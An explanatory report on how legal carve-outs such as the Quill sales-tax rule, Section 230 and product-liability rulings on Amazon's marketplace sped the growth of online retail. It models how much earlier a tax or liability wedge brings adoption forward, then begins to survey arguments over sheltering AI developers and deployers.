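# Legal carve-outs and the pace of technological displacement, from online retail to AI agents

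## What a legal carve-out is and how it can speed up adoption

A legal carve-out exempts one activity or group from a tax, duty or liability that its competitors bear. US law gave online commerce two large ones. Under a rule that the Supreme Court upheld in *Quill* in 1992 and dropped in 2018, a seller did not have to collect sales tax for a state where it had no physical presence. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 still shields websites from most claims over what their users post. Online retail grew under both rules while many shops closed, and people still argue about how much the rules contributed to the closures.

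There is now a similar argument about artificial intelligence. A developer is a company that builds an AI model, and a deployer is a company or person that uses an AI system, such as a retailer that hands customer service to a chatbot. Some firms are both. Much of the dispute concerns AI agents, which take actions for someone, such as buying, booking or changing files, rather than only answering questions. Developers and deployers already have some carve-outs and seek others, mainly in how computing is taxed compared with wages and in limits on liability for what agents do. Critics say that such rules speed up displacement, the loss of jobs or businesses because a new technology does their work. How much they could speed it up can be partly worked out with fairly simple arithmetic once the terms are defined.

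The simplest kind of carve-out is an exception written into a ban. In 1959 Congress barred American unions from "secondary boycotts", in which a union in dispute with an employer pressures that employer's customers or suppliers, and from "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to deal with some other firm. The same statute let garment unions do both. Davies (2020), in *Ebb and Flow in Safe Harbors*, describes how unions in other industries challenged this special treatment as unconstitutional in federal court and lost. Another court refused to extend the exception to lithography, although conditions there were strikingly similar. An exception can be a carve-out even when there is a good reason for it, and Congress made this one to fight sweatshops in a trade that splits its work among many contractors.

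### A subsidy against what?

A carve-out is an implicit subsidy because it gives its holder a financial advantage without any government payment. Calling it a subsidy makes sense only relative to a baseline, which is what the favored party would otherwise pay. If the baseline were a government taxing everything it could, everyone would be receiving a subsidy.

The appeal judges of the World Trade Organization (WTO) ran into this problem in 2000, after the European Communities challenged a US tax exemption for export income. Under trade rules, a government makes a financial contribution, the first element of a subsidy, when it gives up revenue that is "otherwise due". The judges held that those words require "some defined, normative benchmark", and that the benchmark must be the country's own tax rules, since trade law does not tell a country what kind of tax system to have. The panel below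 them had asked what tax the companies would owe without the exemption. The judges accepted that test for this case, but with misgivings. A government could get around it, they wrote, by designing a tax code in which no general rule covers the income. The tax break would then not count as a subsidy under the test, because there would be no rule for the income to be exempt from.

New technologies are often in that position because nobody has yet written a general rule for them. The solution is to use the competitor as the baseline and compare the legal costs of the two ways of doing the same job. An untaxed online sale then receives an implicit subsidy if a shop's sale of the same item is taxed, whether or not lawmakers intended one. The wedge is the percentage difference in cost that the law alone creates between two ways of doing the same thing. A competitor baseline measures a difference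 in treatment but does not show which treatment is right. An 8% wedge would disappear if the state either taxed the online sale or stopped taxing the shop's.

Budget officials have argued for more than half a century about which tax rules count as normal. Kleinbard, in *A Reconsideration of Tax Expenditure Analysis*, traces the argument to 1967, when the Treasury official Stanley Surrey began to speak of "tax expenditures", meaning deliberate departures from normal income-tax rules that serve the same purpose as government spending. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Federal Tax Expenditures* puts their cost at about $1.75 trillion of federal income tax revenue in fiscal year 2025. That figure depends on which rules are treated as normal, and the US Treasury's *Tax Expenditures* uses two baselines. The Tax Policy Center's *Why are tax expenditures controversial?* notes that the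 Treasury includes the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves in its baseline income, while the tax staff of Congress does not.

Chris Edwards of the Cato Institute goes further. Michel's *Reforming the 1974 Budget Act's Definition of Tax Expenditure* summarizes his argument that the official lists lump together two separate things, and that some of the listed provisions merely stop the income tax from taxing the same money twice. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities gives the tax break for buying machinery as an example of a corporate subsidy. Someone who thinks a sound tax system would let firms deduct all investment immediately would count that deduction as part of the baseline, not as a subsidy. The same disagreement applies when a firm is choosing between servers and staff.

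### Taxes, collection duties and lawsuits

Carve-outs take several legal forms that are easy to confuse because they can be worth the same amount of money. An exemption from a tax means that nobody owes it, while an exemption from the duty to collect a tax means that the tax is still owed but the person who would have collected it no longer has to.

Online retail had the second kind of carve-out, in which sellers were exempt from collecting a tax that buyers still owed. Bishop-Henchman, writing as general counsel of the Tax Foundation about the 2018 case that ended the *Quill* rule, points out that this was technically the use tax, which a buyer owes, at the same rate, when a purchase bore no sales tax. In practice few households reported what they owed, and the checkout price was lower by the full amount of the tax. The Hudson Institute argues that the law confers special treatment once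 a seller can use the sales-tax difference as a price advantage to draw customers from other shops. A state can end an exemption from collecting without creating a new tax, since it only needs someone to collect the existing one.

Immunity is protection from being held liable for a given kind of claim. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, describe the immunity of online platforms as setting damages at zero, however large the harm. The amount of damages that immunity removes again depends on the baseline, meaning the rule that would otherwise apply. In one of their examples, a bad actor on a platform posts content that does 40 of harm to outsiders and gives users 15 of benefit. If the platform would otherwise have to pay for all the harm, immunity removes damages of 40. Spier and Van Loo think the right rule is to charge the platform for the harm minus the benefit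 to others, so that it does not take down too much content. On that baseline, immunity removes damages of 25.

Immunity can also be partial. In 1957 the Price-Anderson Act capped the total liability of each nuclear plant licensee for an accident, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* credits the cap with helping to encourage private investment. The insurance pool behind it now exceeds $16 billion. People have disputed for decades whether the cap is a subsidy. An article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation* (2002) lists it among the nuclear industry's implicit subsidies, while The Hill's *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (2016) calls that claim simply incorrect. Supporters of the Act also say that it gives victims an assured fund, which ordinary lawsuits might not. Part of the disagreement is again about the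 baseline, because the cap is worth a great deal to an operator that would otherwise pay every claim in full, but much less to one that would go bankrupt long before the last claim.

A safe harbor is full or partial immunity that its holder keeps only while meeting stated conditions. The definition in Black's Law Dictionary, which Davies quotes, mentions only "protection from liability or penalty", whereas Winston & Strawn's *What Is a Safe Harbor?*, a law firm's glossary entry, adds "when certain conditions are met". The conditions belong in the definition because meeting them costs money, so the advantage of a safe harbor is the liability avoided less the cost of complying. GitHub's *Safe harbors for software collaboration, part 1* (2020) discusses the two main American examples together. Section 230 protects a platform that moderates its users' posts, except in some areas such as federal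 crimes and intellectual property. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects a platform from copyright claims over material it hosts, but only if the platform meets the section's conditions.

Courts can narrow a safe harbor after Congress creates it. According to Davies, the garment unions' exception was nearly absolute at first, but courts later interpreted it in light of its purpose. In 2003, one court held that it does not protect a union against its own members' claims of unfair representation.

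### When a buyer switches

All of these forms affect a buyer's decision to switch. A buyer switches when the price, tax and expected liability of the new way add up to less than those of the old way. Expected liability is the chance of having to pay for harm multiplied by the size of the payment. The buyer may bear it directly, as a deployer might when its AI agent orders the wrong goods for a customer, or indirectly through the price, when the seller has insured against it.

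Suppose a lamp costs $97 in a shop and $100 online, delivery included, so the shop is cheaper before tax. An 8% sales tax raises the shop's price to $104.76. If the online seller collects no tax, the buyer saves $4.76 by ordering online. If the online seller does collect it, the lamp costs $108 online, $3.24 more than in the shop. The difference in tax collection therefore shifts the sale to the seller with the higher pre-tax price.

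Small frictions matter at this scale. A buyer who would pay $5 to avoid waiting for a parcel stays with the shop even when the online lamp is untaxed, because avoiding the wait is worth 24 cents more to them than the saving. The online seller could also charge $104, which still undercuts the shop, and keep most of its advantage as profit, but far fewer hesitant buyers would then switch.

### How much time a wedge is worth

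The lamp example covers a single moment, but the new way usually gets cheaper relative to the old one over the years, so a wedge can also be expressed as an amount of time. The calculation below uses a simple model made for this report, not a finding from the literature.

Let R be the cost of the new way divided by the cost of the old way, before any tax. Suppose R falls at a steady continuous rate g, so that after t years R(t) = R(0) × e^(−gt). When the law treats both alike, the buyer switches once R reaches 1, which happens at t = ln R(0) / g. If the old way bears a tax of w that the new way escapes, the buyer switches earlier, once R reaches 1 + w, at t = [ln R(0) − ln(1 + w)] / g. Subtract the second date from the first and the starting point drops out:

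years gained = ln(1 + w) / g

For w = 8% and g = 5% a year, ln(1.08) is 0.077, and dividing by 0.05 gives 1.54 years, or about a year and a half.

If the shop's price stays at $97 and the online price falls 5% a year, the untaxed online lamp matched the taxed shop lamp about eleven months ago, when it cost $104.76. In about seven months it will cost $97 and would match the shop lamp even if both were taxed. During the year and a half between those dates, which includes today's price of $100, buyers choose the online lamp only because of the carve-out.

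The formula has g in the denominator, so a given wedge brings adoption forward by less time the faster the technology is already getting cheaper. An 8% wedge brings it forward by almost four years if relative cost falls at 2% a year, under five months at 20%, and about eight weeks at 50%. This contradicts a common intuition that favors do the most to speed up technologies that are already moving fast.

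A liability carve-out fits the same formula if expected liability shrinks along with the price. If one online sale in 10,000 leads to a $5,000 award, the expected cost is 50 cents a sale, or 0.5% of the price of a $100 item, and immunity brings the switch forward by about five weeks at g = 5%. If one sale in 1,000 leads to a $50,000 award, the expected cost is $50 a sale, the wedge is 50%, and immunity brings the switch forward by about eight years. The effect of a liability carve-out therefore depends almost entirely on how often the product does harm and how severe that harm is.

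The model assumes that cost is what holds adoption back and that the relative cost falls steadily, and either assumption can fail. If buyers hesitate because they do not trust the seller, or because switching means reorganizing an office, a tax advantage may bring adoption forward very little. The relative cost may fall faster because of the carve-out itself, if early customers give the new sellers the scale to cut costs further, and the formula then understates the effect. The relative cost may also stop falling. If the online lamp stays at $100 while the shop's stays at $97, the wedge causes a switch that would not otherwise happen, instead of bringing one forward.

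### Pace, destination and safety

If costs fall steadily, a wedge affects only when a change comes, but if the fall stalls between 1 + w and 1, the wedge also determines whether the change comes at all. Liability can do the same. Suppose the old way of doing a job costs $100 in total, and the new way carries an expected $110 in liability that does not shrink as the technology gets cheaper. The new way then costs more even if its price is zero, so it would be adopted only with immunity.

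The classic argument for slowing a technology even when it is bound to win comes from *The Great Transformation* (Polanyi, 1944), a history of how market society arose. Polanyi discusses the enclosure of English common fields, which landlords fenced and often turned over to sheep. From the 1490s to the 1640s the Crown legislated against the depopulation that followed. Later historians called those laws futile because enclosure went ahead. Polanyi answers that the laws achieved something by slowing it, since "the rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". In his account, the outcome depended on whether the dispossessed could find new work as fast as they lost the old. The principle is hard to dispute, but the evidence that the laws worked this way is thinner. Polanyi concedes that they never seem to have obstructed enclosure seriously (a lord could sometimes escape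 the penalty by plowing a single furrow across the pasture). He supports his claim that the Crown still slowed enclosure enough to save the country with narrative and doesn't estimate the delay.

Combined with the formula, Polanyi's test creates a problem for critics of carve-outs. A wedge that exists from the beginning moves every switch earlier by about the same amount, without making switches more frequent. Shop workers would face the same losses each year, starting a year and a half sooner. A wedge introduced suddenly is harder on them, because everyone for whom R is already between 1 and 1 + w switches immediately, so a year and a half of change happens at once. The sales-tax rule was older than online shopping, so on this simple account it is the first type, unless the early sales also helped online sellers grow faster than they otherwise would have.

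Safety, meaning the harm a change does while it is under way, is separate from both. Spier and Van Loo mention defective helmets, sold by merchants on Amazon, that were linked to motorcycle deaths. Relief from collecting sales tax could lead a rider to buy a helmet online sooner, but it gives nobody a reason to sell a worse one. Immunity for the platform also makes the online helmet cheaper, by removing an expected cost, but it weakens the platform's reason to check whether the helmet works.

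## The exemptions that sheltered online retail

The sales-tax rule that later helped online sellers began with National Bellas Hess, a mail-order clothing company in North Kansas City, Missouri. The company mailed its catalog around the country twice a year and sent out orders by post or common carrier (a delivery firm that serves the general public). It had no shop, warehouse, salesman or telephone listing in Illinois, but it sold nearly $2.2 million of goods there in about 15 months. Illinois wanted the company to collect use tax, the buyer's counterpart of sales tax, on those sales, and held it liable for the tax even if it had not collected any from buyers. A seller that kept poor records risked a fine of up to $5,000 and six months in prison.

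In *National Bellas Hess, Inc. v. Department of Revenue* (1967), a U.S. Supreme Court majority ruled that Illinois could not make a seller collect use tax if it reached customers there only by mail or common carrier. The majority reasoned that if Illinois could do this, so could every other state and every town with a sales tax, and more than 2,300 localities already had one. Under the ruling, a state could require collection only from sellers with a physical link to it, known as a nexus. The Court had earlier made Sears collect use tax on mail orders in a state where it had shops, and had made Scripto, a Georgia company, collect in Florida, where ten independent salesmen took its orders.

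Justice Abe Fortas dissented. He pointed out that shops in some places had to add as much as 5% in sales tax, and he saw no reason to excuse an out-of-state company that systematically worked the same market. He warned that as sales taxes rose, "this haven of immunity may well increase in size and importance".

### A rule the Court doubted and kept

In 1987 North Dakota challenged the rule by extending the duty to collect to any company that advertised in the state three times in a year. Quill, an office-supply company, had no staff in North Dakota but sold almost $1 million of goods a year there, enough to make it the state's sixth-largest office-supply vendor. The state's highest court sided with the tax office, observing that mail order had become a "goliath" with $183.3 billion in annual sales and that computers had made the paperwork much easier.

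The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992) but threw out half of the reasoning in *Bellas Hess* (1967). *Bellas Hess* had rested on both the Due Process Clause, which protects a company from unfair treatment by a state, and the Commerce Clause, which the Court reads as stopping states from unduly burdening interstate trade. Justice John Paul Stevens's opinion kept only the Commerce Clause half. Congress may authorize a state to burden interstate trade but not to violate due process, so from 1992 on it could have ended the exemption with an ordinary statute. Stevens invited Congress to consider doing so, and members introduced many bills, but none became law.

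Stevens conceded that the rule looked "artificial at its edges" but defended it because it was clear and a large industry had come to rely on it. He also thought it "not unlikely" that the exemption had helped mail order grow. This was a guess, not a measurement, but the justices plainly understood that the rule favored one kind of seller when they chose to keep it. They weren't thinking about the web, since fewer than 2% of Americans had internet access in 1992.

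The physical-presence rule's value to online sellers depended on how little use tax buyers paid on their own. *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc.* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that ended the rule, cites a California estimate that the state collected about 4% of the use tax owed on online and mail-order purchases. Auxier and Rueben (2018) note in *The Evolution of Online Sales Taxes and What's Next for States* that states increasingly let residents report use tax on their income-tax returns, but residents rarely do. If a state with an 8% tax collected 4% of what its residents owed, the average buyer of a $100 item paid 32 cents in tax instead of $8, so the seller's price advantage was nearly as large as the tax. The seller also avoided tracking rates, exemptions and filing dates in thousands of places.

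The physical presence rule applied separately to each company in each state. A company with a single salesperson or warehouse in a state had to collect that state's tax on everything it sold to residents, including orders that never passed through the warehouse. Justice Anthony Kennedy illustrated the result in 2018 with two imaginary online furniture sellers. One keeps a few items in a small warehouse in North Sioux City, South Dakota, and must collect the state's tax. The other ships from a large warehouse just over the border in South Sioux City, Nebraska, and does not have to. A chain with shops in every state had to collect each state's tax, even on sales through its website. The rule therefore favored online sellers without shops over both physical shops and the online arms of companies that had them.

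### How Amazon used the rule

Jeff Bezos described how he used the rule in *Who's Writing the Book on Web Business?* (Taylor, 1996), a magazine interview from the year after Amazon opened. Asked why he had moved from New York to Seattle, he gave four requirements: technical talent, a large stock of books nearby, a pleasant place to live, and a small state. "It made no sense for us to be in California or New York," he said. San Francisco had more programmers but failed what he called the small-state test. He had looked into setting up on an Indian reservation near San Francisco to get the talent without the tax consequences. GeekWire quotes Amazon's first employee giving the same explanation and saying that the company also needed to be within a day's shipping of a big book distributor.

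Under the test, an online seller always has to collect sales tax in its home state, so it benefits from being based where few of its customers live. Washington has a sales tax, but only about 2% of Americans lived there in the mid-1990s, compared with about 12% in California.

Stevens had called the *Bellas Hess* rule a "safe harbor", an apt term because a seller kept its immunity only by staying out of a state. The main drawback of staying out was slower delivery, which Amazon at first limited by choosing its warehouse sites carefully. *Time* reported in 1999 that the company had placed half a dozen warehouses in states with low sales taxes or none.

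Amazon later went further to avoid collecting sales tax. According to Columbia Journalism Review's summary of a 2011 Wall Street Journal investigation, which drew on company documents and more than a dozen former employees and business contacts, Amazon gave traveling staff a color-coded map of the states. One spreadsheet listed nine "safe" states and 19 "bad" ones. Employees were not supposed to solicit customers or promote products in the bad states, which had strict rules or aggressive tax offices. Some former employees recalled being told to carry business cards from a subsidiary, Amazon Digital Services, when they went to California.

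Amazon's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company won orders through low prices, selection and fast delivery, and that more than half of its revenue came from places, many of them abroad, where it already collected sales tax or the local equivalent. Neither point explains the map. But Bezos could point to non-tax advantages from the beginning. He told Taylor that Amazon offered 1.1 million titles while the largest physical bookstore had 175,000, and that it turned over its stock 150 times a year while bookshops managed three or four. How much of Amazon's growth came from the tax rule is an empirical question.

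Amazon also claimed the exemption in states where it had buildings. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Amazon’s Arguments Against Collecting Sales Taxes Do Not Withstand Scrutiny* found that it charged tax on its own sales in only four of the 17 states where it had a physical presence. The company put warehouses in separate subsidiaries and argued that the retailer itself was not there. The Texas tax office learned of an Amazon warehouse near Dallas from a newspaper. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Amazon’s Big Assist from Government* (2014), by a group that campaigns for independent shops, recounts how the state sought $269 million in back taxes, Amazon threatened to close the warehouse, and the state eventually canceled the bill. South Carolina's legislature deliberately favored Amazon, unlike the Supreme Court's rule, by giving it an exemption of four and a half years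 in return for about 1,200 warehouse jobs.

Amazon defended the general rule on constitutional grounds, and one of its executives told Congress in 2012 that the rule was "far from an e-commerce loophole". Charles McLure, a former Treasury official, accused the company in Fortune (2013) of "aiding and abetting tax evasion".

As Amazon grew, the exemption covered fewer of its sales. To deliver faster, it needed warehouses near its customers, and those warehouses required it to collect sales tax in one state after another. Morris (2017) reports that the company began collecting in the last few states, apparently by choice, between late 2016 and April 2017. By the time the Court abolished the exemption, Amazon, its most famous beneficiary, had already stopped using it for its own sales.

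### What the Internet Tax Freedom Act did

For an initial three years, the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred states and localities from taxing internet access, meaning the fee a household pays its provider, unless they were already doing so. Over the same period it barred "multiple" and "discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. Its name is misleading, and people often wrongly credit it with keeping online purchases free of sales tax. The River Cities' Reader, a local paper on the Iowa–Illinois border, described it as a moratorium on "any new Internet taxes" in the same passage that explained why Amazon's sales went untaxed.

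A multiple tax is, roughly, one that a second state puts on a sale without crediting what the first state charged. A discriminatory tax falls on an online sale but not on the same sale made another way. Under the Act, a state with a 6% tax on books could charge 6% on a book from a website, but it could not charge 8% or add a 50-cent fee to web orders alone. The Act therefore allowed ordinary sales taxes. If Congress had let the Act lapse in 2001, Amazon's out-of-state customers would still have seen no tax at checkout, because *Quill* would have prevented their states from making Amazon collect it.

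One clause did concern nexus, barring states from treating the mere ability to reach a seller's out-of-state website as a reason to make the seller collect sales tax. In 1998 this added little to *Quill*, which already required a physical presence. Congress renewed the Act several times and made it permanent in 2016.

### *Wayfair* and the laws that followed

While Congress hesitated, states stretched the idea of physical presence. Under "click-through nexus" laws, an out-of-state seller counted as present if it paid local websites to refer customers. Massachusetts proposed in 2017 that apps on residents' phones and cookies in their browsers should also count. Colorado required sellers to report purchases instead of collecting the tax. In 2016 South Dakota passed a law that directly contradicted *Quill* to get the Supreme Court to reconsider it.

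South Dakota's law required out-of-state sellers to collect sales tax if, in a year, they delivered more than $100,000 of goods or services into the state or made at least 200 separate sales there. This kind of link to a state is called economic nexus, and it depends on how much a company sells there rather than whether it has people or property there. South Dakota sued Wayfair, Overstock and Newegg, three large online retailers with no staff or real estate in the state. Wayfair had advertised not having to charge sales tax as one of the best things about buying from it.

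The Court upheld the approach by five votes to four and overruled both *Bellas Hess* and *Quill*. Writing for the majority, Kennedy called the old rule a "judicially created tax shelter" and argued that it deterred companies from opening shops and warehouses that would otherwise have made sense. He accepted that handling many tax codes was costly but thought the cost had little to do with physical presence. Under the old rule, a business with one salesperson in each state had to deal with every state's tax code, while a business with 500 salespeople in one office and a national website did not.

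Chief Justice John Roberts agreed in dissent that *Bellas Hess* had been wrongly decided, but he would have kept it. He argued that online commerce had grown up around the rule and that Congress should decide whether to change it.

The majority was reassured by three features of South Dakota's law: the sales threshold, the absence of back taxes, and the state's membership in an agreement among more than 20 states to simplify their sales taxes and give sellers free software. The justices did not say that every state must copy them. Most states followed the general pattern, and by December 2019, according to Ballotpedia's *South Dakota v. Wayfair, Inc*, 43 states and the District of Columbia had rules for out-of-state sellers. Sales thresholds vary, with California and Texas setting theirs at $500,000. Several states, including South Dakota in 2023, have dropped the transaction threshold, which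 could apply to a hobbyist who sold 200 stickers for a total of $1,000.

The thresholds left a gap, because much of what people buy on Amazon comes from independent merchants who use the site as a marketplace. By June 2018, Auxier and Rueben noted, Amazon collected tax on its own sales in every state that had a sales tax, but not on its merchants' sales. A few states, including Washington, had started pressing marketplaces to collect that tax shortly before *Wayfair*. Afterward, every state with a general sales tax adopted a "marketplace facilitator" law, ending with Missouri in 2023. These laws require a marketplace to collect the tax if its total sales in the state meet the threshold. If a merchant sells $20,000 of candles a year to Ohioans, Amazon therefore collects tax on the sales she makes there, but she doesn't have to collect it on sales through her own website. Her customers still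 owe use tax on those purchases, so a small part of the old exemption survives for small sellers' sales outside the big platforms.

### Section 230, from message boards to merchandise

The liability exemption grew out of a problem in defamation law. American law had long held publishers responsible for what they printed, but held distributors such as newsstands responsible only for material they knew, or had reason to know, was defamatory. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor. In 1995 a New York state court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy removed offensive posts. An online service could thus increase its legal risk by moderating its message boards.

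Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230. Under its central provision, no online service may "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplies. A second provision protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material.

Courts soon read Section 230's central sentence broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and attached Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran received a flood of abusive calls and sued AOL for acting too slowly after he complained. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim, even though AOL knew about the posts. A newsstand could have been liable once it had notice, so Section 230 gave online services more protection than similar offline distributors. Amazon benefited early on from protection for its reviews. In 2001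 a Washington appeals court used Section 230 to dismiss an author's suit over hostile comments that readers had posted on his books' pages.

Marketplaces then tried to use the law in cases about goods. Edelman and Stemler (2019), in *From the Digital to the Physical*, cite a 2011 ruling by a federal court in Pennsylvania that protected eBay from a suit over allegedly defective products sold by its users, and a 2012 North Carolina case in which the ticket site StubHub escaped a state law against scalping. They argue that judges stretched a defamation law "beyond recognition". (Edelman had advised a hotel trade association, whose members compete with Airbnb, one of the marketplaces the paper criticizes.) Defenders of the broad reading can point to the statute, which declares a policy of keeping the internet largely free of federal and state regulation.

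Section 230's phrase "publisher or speaker" is hard to apply to a suit over a defective product. Someone hurt by an exploding battery may be suing over the listing, which is information the merchant supplied, or over the sale of the battery, which is not information. In the Amazon cases, appeals courts came to separate these two claims.

### Is Amazon a seller?

Most American states apply strict liability to defective products, which means that a seller can be liable for the harm a product causes even if the seller took reasonable care and had no way of spotting the defect. The cases about Amazon's marketplace depended mainly on whether Amazon counted as the "seller" of a merchant's goods under each state's law.

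*Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (2019) concerned a headlamp that a man bought from a marketplace merchant as a gift for friends. Its batteries set the friends' house on fire. Amazon had stored the headlamp in its warehouse and shipped it. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim was about the sale of a product and not the publication of a listing. Amazon still won, because the court decided that a seller under Maryland law is someone who transfers ownership, and Amazon had never owned the headlamp.

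The Texas Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Amazon v. McMillan* (2021), after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control that a merchant in China had sold on Amazon. The court ruled that Amazon was not a seller because it had never legally owned the remote, although it had stored and delivered it and handled the payment. Texas generally shields shops from liability for defects that a manufacturer caused, but not when the manufacturer is beyond the courts' reach, as foreign merchants on Amazon often are. A shop that had bought and stocked the same remote could therefore have been liable.

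Other judges gave more weight to what Amazon did than to who owned the goods. Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in one eye when a ring on her dog's collar broke and the leash sprang back at her. Neither she nor Amazon could find the merchant. In 2019 a federal appeals panel held that Amazon was a seller under a four-part test from Pennsylvania law. The panel found that Amazon was the only party in the distribution chain she could sue, that liability would encourage safety, that Amazon was better placed than buyers to keep defective goods out of circulation, and that it could spread the cost of injuries through its prices. It also ruled that Section 230 blocked any claim that Amazon should have published better warnings. The full court then set the decision aside for rehearing and asked the Pennsylvania Supreme Court to decide the question of state law, but the parties settled first. The ruling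 therefore shows the panel's reasoning but is not binding law.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and badly burned the woman who had bought it. The court reasoned that Amazon had stood between merchant and buyer at every step, because it stored the battery, took the payment, and shipped the order in its own packaging. The court also rejected Amazon's Section 230 defense. The ruling lasted, and the following year another California court extended its reasoning to a hoverboard that a merchant had shipped directly. Amazon could then be strictly liable in California even for products that had not passed through its warehouses.

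The ownership test is easier to apply, and it avoids making a marketplace liable for goods it may never have seen. Its weakness is that Amazon can decide by contract who holds title, while the buyer sees the same website and checkout, and often the same delivery van. A marketplace in a state that uses this test can therefore do most of what a shop does without being liable as one.

That protection came from definitions of "seller" that courts and legislatures had written for ordinary shops and distributors, not online retail. The sales-tax exemption was also unintended, since the justices meant to protect mail-order houses and knew nothing of online shopping in 1967 and little in 1992. The two federal statutes were deliberate internet policy, but Congress aimed one at access charges and discriminatory taxes and the other at what people post. A state legislature can rewrite its definition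 of a seller, as states rewrote their sales-tax laws after *Wayfair*. Where Section 230 applies, it overrides conflicting state law, so only Congress can change the text and federal courts have the last word on how far it reaches.

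## Four views on how the law should treat AI

Lawmakers who exempt AI companies from a tax or a lawsuit today would be doing so deliberately, unlike the justices who sheltered online shops. People who have studied the retail precedent give lawmakers conflicting advice. Some want the law to protect AI while it is new. Others want AI to face the same taxes and liabilities as the workers and firms it competes with. A third group would offer legal protection in exchange for safety measures. Skeptics doubt any of these rules will matter much while AI keeps getting cheaper and more capable.

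### Shelter the new technology

The case for shelter is a version of the infant-industry argument, which economists developed for tariffs. A country's first steel mills may cost more to run than foreign ones only because they are new. If the government keeps foreign steel out for a few years, the mills gain experience, their costs fall, and they can later survive without help. John Stuart Mill accepted the argument in 1848, provided the protection was temporary and the industry could eventually stand on its own. The economist Charles Bastable later added that the eventual gains must exceed the cost of the protection.

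Even an industry that passes both tests may not need help. If a mill will earn enough later to cover its early losses, investors should be willing to fund those losses. The argument for help therefore holds only if something stops them. They may be unable to judge a risk nobody has taken before, or most of the benefit may go to people who pay the mill nothing, such as rivals who copy its methods.

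Austan Goolsbee, a University of Chicago economist who had estimated how much a sales tax would cut online buying, applied the argument to the web. He called a tax moratorium a good idea for the time being, according to ClickZ's *Sales Tax Would Hurt E-Commerce*: "You want to let [Internet retail] grow and get started." He also expected the moratorium to end. Once online retail outgrew mail order, he said, states would feel the lost revenue, and the two would need "some kind of harmonization".

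The Clinton White House had already made restraint official policy in July 1997, in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. The *Framework* said the private sector should lead and governments should avoid "undue restrictions". It argued that business models were changing so fast that a rule would probably be out of date by the time it passed, especially if it named a particular technology. But it also supported uniform contract rules and more certainty about liability, because many buyers and sellers were wary of the internet when they could not tell which contracts courts would enforce or what they could be liable for.

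The White House asked for no new taxes on online commerce and for neutrality between online and conventional sales. Neutrality, though it sounded protective, would have required a distant website to collect the same tax as a local shop, which *Quill* prevented. The two principles are consistent only if collecting a use tax that buyers already owed does not count as a new tax.

Anupam Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, gave the fullest defense of the idea that such choices mattered. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, Chander (2014) credits Section 230, the copyright safe harbor of 1998, and the lack of a general privacy law with making American companies, rather than European, Korean or Japanese ones, the suppliers of the world's internet services. He argues that universities and venture capital may explain why Silicon Valley beat other parts of the United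 States, but not why it beat other countries. He calls these legal choices "a kind of cobbled industrial policy" because the White House, Congress and the courts each made some of them.

His explanation starts with investors. He imagines a venture capital firm around 2005 considering a start-up that is less than a year old, has millions of users and is losing money. If a court could hold the company responsible for the text, photos and videos its users share, damages might wipe out the investment, or an injunction might force the company to hire more monitors than its revenue could pay for. American law removed much of that risk just when a young company needed cash to survive. The infant-industry argument needs a reason why investors might refuse to fund a service that would later pay for itself, and the liability risk supplies one.

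Chander then describes the legal risks companies faced elsewhere. In 2009 South Korea's Supreme Court held four web portals liable for users' defamatory posts and said they had to remove such material even if the victim had not asked. The largest award was only about $5,700, but each new post could lead to another award. Google and Yahoo kept their search servers out of Japan because they feared its copyright law. In 2006 Facebook began showing users a feed of their friends' activity without asking them to opt in. Chander doubts that a European company could have done so under a directive that required "unambiguous" consent.

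His most telling example, by contrast, is Netflix's connection to Facebook, which Netflix launched in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated, leaving out the United States. A 1988 US law, which Congress passed after a newspaper obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental records, required a customer's consent each time a company disclosed what that customer had watched. Minimum damages were $2,500 per violation, so one violation for each of Netflix's roughly 20 million American subscribers would have come to $50 billion, more than the company was worth. Because the companies and the product were the same everywhere, this is good evidence that a legal rule can keep a product off the market. Congress later relaxed the rule.

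It is much harder to show that law made the whole industry. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Columbia law professor Anu Bradford (2024) accepts that American companies account for 73% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and European ones for less than 4%. She lists Chander among the scholars who attribute that gap to law, but she offers other explanations. Europe has a fragmented market, less venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and less success in attracting foreign talent. Amazon, for example, could sell English-language books to a whole continent, while a European online bookseller faced a different language in each country. Bradford also mentions labor law, because California does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

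The United States differs from Europe in all these respects, so comparing countries cannot separate the effects of these differences. Korea is also a difficult case for Chander, because it produced successful portals and social networks of its own. He answers that the presence of American giants, which local authorities hesitate to challenge, can protect such companies. That may explain how they survived, but not how they began. The Korean social network Cyworld started in 1999, five years before Facebook, though Korea adopted some of its strictest rules only later.

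A better test is to compare kinds of companies. If Section 230 made the difference, the American lead should be widest among firms that carry other people's content. Some of the evidence fits. In a 2023 *Forbes* ranking that Bradford cites, the only companies based in the European Union among the 20 largest technology firms were ASML, SAP and Accenture, which sell chip-making machines, business software and consulting. But Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia also lead the world, and their main businesses owe little to Section 230. Bradford's rival list of factors has the same weakness as Chander's, since her comparison cannot show how much each one contributed. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Chander's title, that legal risk stopped particular products and probably scared off some investors.

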